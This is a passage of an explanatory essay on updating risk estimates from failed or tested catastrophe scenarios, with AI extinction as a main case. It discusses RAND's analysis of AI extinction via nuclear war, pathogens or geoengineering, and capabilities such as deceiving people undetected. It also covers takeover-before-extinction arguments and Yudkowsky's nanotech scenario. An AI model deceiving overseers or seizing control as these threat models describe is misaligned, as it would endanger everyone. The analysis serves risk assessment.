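This argument can become an excuse if an advocate responds to every failed scenario by saying that the real danger lies in routes beyond human understanding. If failed scenarios shouldn't change our estimate at all, the rule about expected evidence implies that a successful one shouldn't either. But a detailed, workable route to extinction would alarm almost anyone, so the failures must lower the estimate, even if only slightly.

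The most convincing scenarios may also be missing because they would be dangerous to publish. Nielsen observes that the strongest argument for a catastrophic risk would be a complete, workable plan for causing the catastrophe. When an investor complained to him that pessimists about AI never describe convincingly how things will go wrong, Nielsen sympathised but thought their vagueness was something to celebrate.

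The published scenarios are then a *censored sample*, meaning that somebody has removed certain cases. Suppose researchers privately study ten ways to start a pandemic, find that two would work, and publish only the other eight. Readers who check those eight will find that they all fail and may conclude that the danger is small. If people always withhold a workable route, *q* is zero for the published record, and the failure of every scenario in it should not change the readers' estimate. The gaps in the record should not make them more worried either, because the record might look much the same if there were nothing to withhold. A government could learn more by asking a few trusted reviewers to examine the withheld scenarios in confidence. The solar storm scenario does not have this problem, because nobody could use a description of a solar storm to cause one.

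Publishing a scenario can change the risk itself as well as the evidence about it. Nielsen imagines a convincing argument, made around 1940, that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire. It would have made governments much less likely to build the weapons, and so helped prevent the disaster it described. Similarly, if the operator buys more transformers after reading the engineers' report, the risk falls because the operator acted, not because the scenario was unsound. The engineers can avoid confusion by stating whether their 10% assumes that everyone carries on as before.

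### What an analyst learns by thinking

The engineers may spend a month on a scenario without collecting any new data. It seems natural that the work could still change their estimate, but the standard theory of belief has trouble explaining how. In that theory, called Bayesian, people hold beliefs as probabilities and revise them when they learn new facts. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out a consequence for facts they already know. If somebody is certain of the evidence *e*, its probability is 1, so for any hypothesis *h*

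P(h given e) = P(h),

and the evidence can't raise her confidence in the hypothesis at all. Yet scientists argue from old evidence all the time. In 1915 Einstein supported his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in the orbit of Mercury that astronomers had known about for more than half a century.

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, answers that Einstein, who already knew about the orbit, learned something new when he discovered that his theory accounted for it. The standard Bayesian theory cannot represent this kind of discovery because it assumes that people already know every logical consequence of their beliefs. Garber finds that assumption absurd, since he thinks it is no more irrational not to know the smallest prime number above a million than not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

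The engineers can learn in the same way. Suppose they have always known that the operator keeps 12 spare transformers, that an extreme storm could destroy 40, and that a new one takes nine months to arrive. While working through the scenario, they put the three facts together for the first time and realise that the grid would be 28 transformers short for most of a year. If this raises their probability of slow replacement from 50% to 80%, the total risk becomes

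0.8 × 18% + 0.2 × 2% = 14.8%.

Garber makes an exception for a hypothesis that somebody constructed to fit the evidence. Since its author knew it would fit, she learns nothing from the fit. A scenario writer who begins with the 12 spares and invents a storm just large enough to exhaust them can't count the shortage as support for her story. The engineers also need to check whether they already took the shortage into account in their original 10% estimate. If they did, raising the estimate now would count it twice.

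Philosophers still dispute the solution. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that approaches like Garber's can't solve the problem and that the ordinary Bayesian theory can. An engineer can use an implication she had overlooked without settling this dispute, which is about how to represent such reasoning. But she does have to state the implication in a form a colleague can check, such as "We would be 28 transformers short." If she can say only that the blackout now feels more real, she has probably just found it easier to imagine, and her estimate should not change.

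### Changes of mind that people can predict

Joe Carlsmith estimated AI risk at 5% using six premises, and later used the rule about expected evidence to criticise that figure. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (May 2023) describes people who become much more worried each time a company releases a better AI model. Their reaction makes sense if the model surprised them, but if they had expected a model that good, most of the worry should already have been in their estimate.

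His example is a person who thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a model of the future, will be "scary smart". She would put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Her estimate today should therefore be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

In practice, she may find it hard to take a distant, abstract model seriously. She guesses that she would put the probability of catastrophe at 20% if the model turned out to be scary smart, and arrives at 18% overall. When the model does turn out to be scary smart, as she predicted, she jumps to 50%.

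Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. His 65% for the first premise and 5% for all six together imply a risk of only about 8% once the relevant AI systems exist. When he imagined facing machines that outperform people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would suggest.

The rule also means that the chance of an estimate growing to *x* times its present size can't be more than 1 in *x*. If the engineers, at 10%, thought there was a 60% chance of later reaching 20%, those cases alone would contribute 12 percentage points to an average that has to be 10%. The limit is severe for very low estimates. Carlsmith mentions the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk from AI at one in five million. Someone with that estimate should think there is at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of ever finding good reason to go above 0.2%. Likewise,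 someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should think there is at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

Similarly, a sceptic may say that she will keep her estimate below 0.1% until the argument for AI risk has passed peer review in a leading journal. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of that within ten years, and that it would raise her estimate to 2%, then the average of her possible future estimates is at least 0.4%, so she can't consistently stay below 0.1% now.

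Some predictable increases are legitimate. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace about a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign one mile ahead saying there is none. The passengers should be 80% confident that they will see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%. The 20% chance of seeing the sign and lowering it to zero balances this. Similarly, someone who thinks that advanced AI will probably arrive, and will probably be safe, can expect to grow more worried as it approaches. But seeing no sign raises the passengers' estimate by only 2 percentage points, and a passenger who raised it from 8% to 50% would need some other reason.

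All this assumes that people trust their later judgement. Someone with a fear of flying knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but that gives her no reason to think so now. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self, who will have seen more, and he would take it seriously if that self were less afraid. The engineers have reason to trust their later judgement if they expect it to change because of evidence about the grid, such as a failed emergency drill, but not if they expect it to change because of a frightening film about a blackout.

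People also shouldn't keep an old estimate just to be consistent. Carlsmith more than doubled his 5% soon after publishing it, although under the rule he should have thought this less than 50% likely. He allows that new evidence may have justified the change, but suspects that he was simply wrong before, and recommends saying "oops" in such cases. An engineer who gave the ice storm 0.01% last year and now finds good reasons for 3% should use 3%, even though her earlier figure implied that she would almost certainly never reach it.

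### Questions to answer before changing the estimate

The engineers can work through six questions in this order whenever a scenario proves harder or easier than they expected.

1. **What exactly did we find?** A flaw in the March story leaves the total almost unchanged. Ruling out the whole solar-storm route directly removes its 1.5 points and no more.
2. **Did our estimate already include it?** If the 10% took account of the spare transformers, their number isn't a reason to change it now.
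3. **How likely was this result if the danger is real, and how likely if it isn't?** The answer has to allow for how good the search was, who chose the scenario, and whether anyone would have withheld a version that works.
4. **Which other routes does the finding affect?** If it bears on a shared cause, first revise the probability of that cause, and then recalculate the total.
5. **Can anyone switch to another method?** If so, use the success rate of the best method that remains, and consider whether the attacker knows what we know.
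6. **What would we have done if the result had gone the other way?** Weight both new estimates by how likely each result was. If the average isn't the estimate we started with, correct the starting estimate or the size of the change.

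## Two AI scenarios that were examined and found difficult

In 2023 a physicist examined one way an AI might try to kill everyone, an attack with microscopic machines. In 2025 a team at RAND examined three others. Both investigations found serious obstacles, and both started arguments about whether people should therefore worry less about AI.

### RAND's three means of extinction

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, wrote *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* with his colleagues Lathrop and Moon. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that they began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. People seemed too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered for AI to wipe out. One sound counterexample would refute the hypothesis, so they looked for one.

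They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, so their study examines only one step toward catastrophe. They also set the highest possible threshold, human extinction. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the species, so a war or plague that killed billions of people but left that many alive would not count.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusions. Geoengineering here means deliberately overheating the planet with manufactured greenhouse gases.

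| Means | Main obstacle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Some people would most likely survive | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Isolated communities would escape | Undetermined, but not ruled out |
| Geoengineering | The attacker would have to hide production on an industrial scale | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

Vermeer doubts that even the world's entire stock of more than 12,000 warheads could kill everyone, whether by explosions, fallout or nuclear winter. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive.

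Geoengineering was the biggest problem for the hypothesis. The report calls it only "a potential falsification" because people could in principle do the same thing without AI, and the team couldn't say how AI would be instrumental. So the team found that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but could not sustain its original claim. Even finding no counterexample would have been little evidence about moderate risks, because a scenario can have a 5% chance of working without being a conclusive threat.

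The team also identified four capabilities an AI would need to use any of the three means: the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer says an AI lacking any of the four would fail.

All three means share these obstacles. If power stations and data centres stop working once their staff are dead, an AI that depends on them will stop too, whichever weapon it has used. But evidence that AI is acquiring one of the four capabilities should raise the estimate for all three means. The capabilities may also arrive together, since robots that can run a power station could also help an AI control other physical systems. Multiplying four separate low probabilities would then repeat the mistake in Silver's forecast. Vermeer accepts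 that somebody might build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without intending to.

Assessing the three methods separately doesn't establish what an attacker could do with all of them. The report acknowledges that a capable adversary might combine methods, and that a shattered society would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

### Takeover before extinction

The strongest published criticism comes from the Existential Risk Observatory (2025), a group that tries to draw public attention to such dangers. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the group objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three means. Vermeer's team was trying to predict the choices of something that might be far more intelligent than they are.

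This is a fair complaint about how thorough the search was. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician who examine three familiar dangers could easily miss a fourth. But some of what they found would still apply to it. Any quick method of killing everyone has to reach people on remote islands and in polar research stations, and finish before the attacker's own power supply fails.

The Observatory's second, more damaging objection is that those who seize power seldom do it by killing all their subjects. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the population. Including the soldiers killed in the preceding days would still give well under 0.1%. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

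If an AI took over first, most of the obstacles RAND identified would disappear. The AI could order people to build robots that would let it manage without them. It would no longer have to hide, and it could spend a century looking for isolated communities. The difficulty RAND found is therefore specific to a fast attack on a world that people still run.

However, the Dutch expected to survive surrendering. People who knew they would be killed afterward would have less reason to surrender, though an AI needn't tell them. Rotterdam is good evidence that a takeover can succeed with few deaths, but it isn't evidence of whether the new ruler would go on to kill everyone. Redwood Research guessed that about a quarter of AI takeovers would end in extinction. That fraction depends mostly on the AI's goals, which RAND had left out of its question.

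RAND's narrow scope is reasonable, because its team could count warheads and estimate survivors. In the Observatory's scenario, an AI might manipulate what people believe or steal money to hire helpers, and the Observatory concedes that calculation would do little to prove or disprove this. Readers of the Observatory's essay complained that it had changed the criteria and offered no concrete counterexample. A study of one step is still useful to someone who disagrees about the other steps, provided nobody presents it as an estimate of the whole risk.

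It is also most useful for dangers that begin with people. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally worry about two broad paths to catastrophe: people using very powerful AI as a weapon, and people losing control of it. Terrorists helped by an AI would face nearly every obstacle RAND describes, and they probably wouldn't have a century to overcome them.

RAND has since studied loss of control separately. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes his work with Moon on how AI could gradually erode people's capacity to set and pursue their own goals. He warns that there may be no dramatic moment when they lose it. This scenario doesn't require an attack, so the difficulty of killing everyone is no reason to think it unlikely.

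That difficulty also gives little reassurance about catastrophes short of extinction. The Observatory, which finds the full report more worrying than Vermeer's article, points out that the report treats two nuclear dangers as serious: an AI could deceive leaders into using nuclear weapons, or gain unauthorised control of them. The report excludes these as extinction risks only because some people would survive the resulting war.

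Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. Together, these measures would make all three means of causing extinction harder to use for any attacker, human or not, including one that can switch methods. He also opposes halting AI development, arguing that people care a great deal about its benefits. That is a judgement about what risk is worth taking, and a reader could reject it while accepting all his findings about extinction.

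### Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario

RAND's team chose means that people commonly regard as threats to humanity's existence, rather than the ones that the most worried writers on AI consider most likely. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently intelligent system would soon be able to do without human infrastructure. His own example uses nanotechnology, which means building machines at the scale of molecules. In it, an AI with internet access uses people who don't know what they are helping to make, and obtains microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air. The machines spread around the world, enter people's bodies and kill everyone at a set time. He called them "diamondoid bacteria", after a family of strong, cage-shaped carbon molecules.

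Yudkowsky presents this as a "lower-bound model" of how such an AI could kill everyone. He means that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could do at least this much and might well find a better method. If the scenario fails, the AI's abilities could still exceed those it describes, but that would need a separate argument.

Yudkowsky says he usually picks nanotechnology because others have analysed in detail what looks physically attainable. That makes it a more important example than Karnofsky's customer-service systems. Yudkowsky thought the example was well supported, so a reader who finds it weak learns something about his judgement as well as about nanotechnology.

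### What happened when scientists tried

The most detailed examination is *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots* (titotal, 2023), by a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. It traces the idea to Eric Drexler, who proposed in the late twentieth century that tiny factories could assemble materials molecule by molecule. If each factory could build another, there would soon be a vast number of them.

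In the early 2000s, a small group of researchers called the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build a nanofactory. They planned to place individual atoms on a diamond surface, build complex structures, run many such operations in parallel, and finally construct a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have factories on the market by 2030.

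Nearly all their work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. At this scale a tool has to form a chemical bond with its cargo and then break it, because it can't just grip and let go. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the wall, and tearing your hand away. In the simulation, the better of two designs pulled the atoms back up four times out of five. Two tools that touched could also fuse and become useless. A later paper claimed that the better design worked every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

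Only one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined the project. It spent ten months on diamond and obtained a few blurred images of the surface. The researchers needed clear images to tell whether they had placed an atom correctly, so they switched to silicon. With silicon, they operated a tiny mechanical switch but didn't build anything atom by atom. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s.

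titotal guesses that such factories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. Moriarty agreed that Yudkowsky's scenario is very distant. Scientists at IBM had spelled out the company's initials in single atoms 33 years earlier, he noted, and in all that time nobody had used the same kind of instrument to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. Supporters of the idea have also been wrong about dates before. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology of this kind would arrive by 2010.

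Another critique, *Grey goo is unlikely*, argues that controlling atoms so precisely takes a large, flexible arrangement of other atoms, much like an enzyme. Machines that work this way would start to resemble living cells and might lose their supposed advantages over cells.

### Whether a superintelligence would face the same obstacles

None of this history involves a superintelligence. One reader complained that the essay showed how difficult the problem was for human researchers, while Yudkowsky's claim was about something much more capable. titotal replied that the essay examined one proposed method and was not meant to refute AI risk in general.

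The essay does discuss faster research, but mainly over the next decade or so and assuming no "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Under those assumptions, titotal expects practical work to slow an AI down. Good simulations can take weeks on a supercomputer, and somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed. Robots could do some of this, but the AI would have to build the robotic laboratories first, without help from nanotechnology. Another reader noted that if research became only six times faster, 60 years would shrink to ten.

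A third reader imagined 10,000 of the best scientists with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but limited computing power and almost no experiments. The reader gave them about a 40% chance of working out how to build the machines, and thought a sufficiently advanced superintelligence would do better. But the reader considered nanotechnology mostly unimportant, because weaker AI systems would have made people obsolete before anything so powerful existed.

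Proof that the machines would break a physical law would be a much stronger objection than a list of failed experiments. One reader looked for an energy limit. Turning carbon dioxide into diamond takes about 390 kilojoules per mole (a standard count of molecules), and the reader estimated that machines using all the sunlight that reaches Earth would need thousands of years to convert 1% of the atmosphere. A second reader redid the calculation and got 30 years for all the carbon dioxide in the air.

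Both used a figure of about 10²⁰ moles of carbon dioxide, which is more than a thousand times too high. The atmosphere holds roughly 7.5 × 10¹⁶ moles, so the energy needed is

7.5 × 10¹⁶ × 390,000 joules ≈ 3 × 10²² joules,

or about two days of sunlight. Real machines would capture only a small part of that light, but they also wouldn't need to convert all the carbon dioxide. So this calculation doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's scenario, and the case against it still rests on engineering difficulties that a superintelligence might or might not overcome. They are a reason to give the scenario a lower probability, especially for an AI only slightly better than human scientists.

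The research may not have stopped completely, either. One reader knew of two or perhaps three private companies pursuing the idea, although their attempts aren't evidence that the machines will work.

### Whether one failed example should count

Some readers thought the details of the machines hardly mattered, because an AI could use engineered microbes instead. When asked how, one of them said that explaining it would be dangerous, so outsiders can't tell whether the microbes would work.

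A reader then gave the example of an imaginary ship. Alice repeatedly says it will sink because its boilers are about to explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are fine, she says it will hit a sandbar instead. The reader thought that Alice might still be right, but that people should trust her prediction somewhat less than before.

An opposing reader changed the story so that the danger was MacGyver, a television hero famous for improvising his way out of trouble, who is trying to sink the ship. Exploding the boilers is then only one example of what he might do. This reader put the chance that the ship would sink at 56.4%, and kept it there after learning that the boilers were safe. The first reader answered that if Alice's side offered its ten clearest examples and all ten failed, everyone's estimate should fall, so a single failure should lower it at least slightly.

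The first reader is right, and the change doesn't have to be tiny. Suppose ten failures would lower the estimate from 56.4% to 40%. The *odds* (the chance that the ship sinks divided by the chance that it doesn't) would fall from 1.29 to 0.67. If the failures are independent and equally strong evidence, each one multiplies the odds by about 0.94, so the first lowers the estimate to 54.8%. To stay at 56.4%, the opponent would have to believe that the failure was about as likely whether or not MacGyver could sink the ship.

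The failure has a clearer effect on whether everyone would die without warning. As one reader pointed out, if nanotechnology were easy, an AI could prepare in secret and wouldn't need factories, supply chains or human workers. Otherwise, it would probably have to do more that people could notice. titotal thought people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping an attempt to build the nanomachines.

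### How far two readers should move

One hypothetical reader gives extinction from AI a 1% chance this century, and another gives it 50%. All the figures that follow are invented.

The reader whose estimate is 1% thinks there is a 10% chance that a powerful AI will try to kill everyone, and a 10% chance that it would succeed if it tried, because people are so widely scattered. RAND's team began with the same reason for doubt but could not fully defend it. If RAND's conclusion about geoengineering leads her to raise the chance of success to 15%, her total rises to 1.5%. Another reader might have reached 1% from a 2% chance of an attempt and a 50% chance of success. The obstacles RAND found mostly give her reason to lower the chance of success. If she lowers it to 40%, her total falls to 0.8%.

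The reader at 50% gets 45 of her 50 percentage points from scenarios in which AI takes over first, and only five from sudden attacks by the means that RAND studied. Even if she halves those five points after reading the report, she ends at 47.5%. If 40 of her points had instead depended on the belief that an AI could kill everyone by launching the world's nuclear weapons, and RAND persuaded her to remove nine-tenths of them, she would fall to 14%, unless she thought the AI would use something else.

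In the nanotechnology scenario, the overall estimate changes little because the AI could often switch to another method. Suppose 20 of the pessimist's 50 percentage points come from attacks with self-copying machines, and the critique persuades her that a quarter of those attacks, worth five points, would fail because the AI couldn't build the machines. If the AI would succeed by another method in 80% of those cases, her estimate falls by only one point, to 49%. But if the other methods would all give some warning, her estimate of extinction without warning falls from 20% to 15%, which matters to anyone deciding whether to spend money on detection.

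In the same proportions, the reader at 1% would go down to 0.98%. Her main doubts are probably about whether anybody will build a hostile superintelligence, and she can't learn much about that from experiments on diamond.

To bring the pessimist from 50% down to 1%, a finding would have to be 99 times as likely if AI is not going to cause extinction as if it is. Bringing the other reader up to 50% would take equally strong evidence in the opposite direction. RAND's difficulties with the three means and the failed diamond experiments could easily have happened whether or not AI is going to cause extinction, so neither result can settle most of the disagreement between the two readers.

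## Checking a scenario's steps against experiments and events

The reader at 1% and the reader at 50% can look for evidence without waiting to see whether AI kills everyone, because some of the steps towards such a disaster would be visible well before the end, and people can try others on a small scale. Similarly, the grid operator can test part of the solar-storm scenario without blacking out a country, by timing its crews as they fetch a spare transformer from the depot and connect it.

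To turn a step into a test, the engineers write down in advance what they will observe, by when, and which result will count as the step happening. For example, "replacement is slow" becomes "crews need more than 14 days to get a spare transformer running". They also have to check that the test is relevant to the step, because they would learn nothing about a shortage of spares from a drill that needs only one.

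### When a step happens

Suppose the large solar storm arrives. The engineers had given it a 12% chance, and now it is certain, so the solar-storm route rises from 1.5% to

1.5% / 12% = 12.5%,

which is the product of the two steps that remain, 25% and 50%. The total risk rises from 10% to about 20%, provided the storm tells them nothing about the other routes.

The engineers' estimate of 1.5% before the storm wasn't wrong, since it is the average of a 12% chance of 12.5% and an 88% chance of zero. Years without a storm lower the estimate. If a storm is equally likely every year, then after ten years without one, the chance of a storm in the remaining ten is about 6%, and the estimate for the route falls to 0.8%.

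The engineers will usually learn more than just that the step has happened. Their instruments would also show how strong the storm was. They earlier estimated the chance of a long blackout at 24% after an extreme storm and 1% after a less extreme one. If the storm was less extreme, the route's probability falls below its original 1.5%, even though the event they feared has happened.

### When a step can be repeated

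Some steps can happen many times, and then the engineers can combine their judgement with a count. Say they think an emergency delivery of a transformer has a 10% chance of failing. They decide that this judgement deserves the weight of ten trials, as if they had already watched ten deliveries and seen one fail. The operator then runs 20 drills, and three fail. That makes four failures in 30 trials, so the new estimate is

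(1 + 3) / (10 + 20) = 13.3%.

If the old estimate of a step's probability is *p*, with the weight of *n* trials, and the step then happens *k* times in *m* new trials, the new estimate is (*np* + *k*) / (*n* + *m*).

The weight matters most when there are few trials. An engineer who gave her 10% estimate the weight of 100 trials would raise it only to 10.8%, while one who gave it the weight of two would raise it to 14.5%. Her weight is the number of drills it would take to move her estimate halfway to the rate they showed.

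The rule assumes that the drills resemble real deliveries. Crews who drive on clear roads in June may do much worse after a disaster. If the engineers think a drill provides only half as much evidence as a real delivery, they can count 20 drills as ten trials with 1.5 failures, which gives 12.5%.

### Accident precursors at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have the longest record of this kind of checking. In 1978 Harold Lewis's review group recommended applying the Reactor Safety Study's methods to incidents at working plants, and an inquiry into Three Mile Island made a similar request. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded with a programme that looks for accident *precursors*, incidents that include some of the steps towards a damaged reactor core.

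The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Plant operators must report certain incidents. If an incident looks serious enough, analysts take a computer model of that plant, mark as failed whatever actually failed, and leave everything else at its usual reliability. The model gives the probability that the core would have been damaged. If someone finds broken equipment before it is needed, analysts calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it was broken. An incident usually counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least one in 1,000.

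The significant ones include:

| Incident | What happened | Estimated chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, 1975 | A fire in the cables disabled safety equipment | 40% |
| Rancho Seco, 1978 | Instruments failed and the steam generators dried out | 30% |
| Davis-Besse, 1985 | The plant lost its normal feedwater and an operator shut off the emergency supply | 1% |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Inspectors found damage to the reactor vessel head, among other faults | 0.6% |

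Three Mile Island isn't on the list because its core was damaged. For the significant precursors before that accident, the probabilities of core damage add up to about 0.95, so if reactors went through the same incidents again, we would expect roughly one damaged core. The Reactor Safety Study's rate had implied only a 2% chance of a damaged core by the time of the accident.

Analysts calculated these probabilities afterwards, so nobody could have used this list as a warning in 1979. The NRC also says that its simpler early calculations may have exaggerated some incidents, while its early screening probably missed others. But even if the sum is ten times too high, the corrected figure would still be several times what the study implied.

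Two incidents, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, account for almost three-quarters of the 0.95. Risk is similarly concentrated in recent figures. Operators filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), and analysts looked closely at 24 of them. They identified ten precursors that year and 74 over the decade, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Two of the 74 account for about 65% of their combined risk. Counting incidents is therefore a poor way to judge whether a system is getting safer, unless somebody also estimates how close each one came to catastrophe.

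### What a near miss is evidence of

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* records that an operator realised what was wrong about 25 minutes later and closed a second valve. The reactor was running at 9% of full power, which probably gave him more time. Derivan, who was the shift supervisor on duty, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. It began almost exactly like the accident at Three Mile Island 18 months later, where nobody closed the second valve in time.

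Such an incident can suggest danger, because the early steps of the accident happened, or safety, because a later barrier held. Most people see safety. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers judge near misses as successes and then feel safer. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) adds that people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur go on to make riskier decisions. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* describes these researchers' distinction between "resilient" near misses, in which good work prevented the accident, and "vulnerable" ones, in which luck did. It treats them mainly as two ways of seeing the same event.

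An analyst doesn't have to choose a way of seeing it, because she can update the two parts separately. Suppose the managers of a fuel depot expect a tank to overflow once in 20 years, and think the automatic shut-off fails 10% of the time. The risk of a major spill is then 5% × 10%, or 0.5% a year. In the next five years tanks overflow twice, and the shut-off works both times. If the first estimate had the weight of 20 years and the second the weight of ten trials, the managers now have three overflows in 25 years, or 12% a year, and one failure in 12 trials, or 8.3%. The new risk is

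12% × 8.3% = 1% a year.

The shut-off seems slightly more reliable than before, but the risk has doubled. If there had been only one overflow in the next 20 years, as the managers expected, and the shut-off had worked, the risk would have fallen to about 0.45%. People can therefore be right to feel safer after a near miss, but only if such incidents are no more frequent than they thought and the barrier prevented the accident. If a passing driver noticed the overflow and closed a valve by hand, the managers should record that the shut-off failed.

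At Davis-Besse, a valve stuck open, and one operator's diagnosis stopped the accident from progressing. Valves of this kind stuck open nine times at plants from the same manufacturer before Three Mile Island. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning never reached them.

### A laboratory trial of one link

In some scenarios of terrorism involving AI, an untrained person learns laboratory work from a language model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that step in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the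 leading language models with the safety filters switched off. The others had only the internet.

The main test was whether people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily have produced that difference. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

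By a rough calculation, this result is about 2.5 times as likely if the models make no difference to a novice's chance of success as it is if they double that chance. Someone who had given those two possibilities equal odds should now put the probability of doubling at a little under 30%.

Other measurements favoured the models. People using them were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less confidence than the main test. The evidence as a whole suggests a modest benefit and counts against a very large one.

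Experts and superforecasters had expected success rates of 27% with language models and 12% without. Both forecasts were much too high, so the work was harder than the forecasters had thought. Both groups of participants named YouTube as the most helpful resource. When estimating a scenario's probability, the low success rate matters as much as the difference between the groups, because a small chance of success stays small if language models increase it only by a small factor.

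These results concern only one step in the scenario. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of running a whole project. They had eight weeks, while a determined group might have years. With more time, the extra progress at the intermediate stages could lead to more successes. The trial also provides little evidence about how much a model would help a trained biologist, who can tell when its advice is wrong.

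The result is quickly becoming outdated. The participants started with models from mid-2025 and received two newer ones in August, during the last weeks of the trial. The paper appeared in February 2026. By October 2026 all of these models were more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of their successors. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the result to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

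The rule for combining judgements with trials can allow for this. Suppose a researcher gave a novice with a language model a 10% chance of completing the core tasks, and gave that estimate the weight of ten trials. If she counts the 77 participants in full, her estimate falls to 5.7%. If she thinks results from old models should count only a tenth as much for new ones, it falls to 7.9%. The 6.6% completion rate for people without models should stay accurate for longer, since laboratory work changes more slowly than AI does.

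### Grading "AI 2027"

A scenario that includes dates can be checked against events as those dates pass. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI then kills nearly everyone.

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared actual progress with predicted progress for each of the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group estimated that it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. By July 2026, the group had raised its estimate of the pace to closer to 75%.

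The 65% depends partly on the group's decision to average by category, which it made because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. Weighting every prediction equally would have given 75% from the start. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said it had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025. Progress measured from that inflated starting point looks slower than it was, so the grade was arguably too harsh.

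Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. For example, AI companies advertised personal assistants that few people used. But the story put its leading company three to nine months ahead, and the real lead was at most two months. The group also admits that some predictions were easy and that part of its description of how companies train AI was already true when it published the story, so getting these right counts for little.

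The successes may not make the later, catastrophic steps more likely. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written an earlier scenario, and *Introducing AI 2027* offers its success as a reason to take the new one seriously. Four years later, that earlier scenario read as a "basically reasonable history", which is good evidence that he can foresee the direction of AI progress. But the catastrophe depends on what goals very capable systems would have and whether people could control them, and someone who forecasts AI progress well could still be wrong about both.

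Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the authors understand advanced AI deeply and an 80% chance that they are only good at extending trends. If they understand it deeply, the early steps have an 80% chance of coming true, and the catastrophic ones then have a 30% chance. If they are only extending trends, the figures are 70% and 5%. The whole scenario starts at

0.2 × 80% × 30% + 0.8 × 70% × 5% = 7.6%.

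When the early steps come true, the estimate rises to 10.6%, almost entirely because fewer steps remain. The reader's confidence that the authors understand AI deeply rises only from 20% to 22%, because people who are good at following trends would probably have predicted those steps too.

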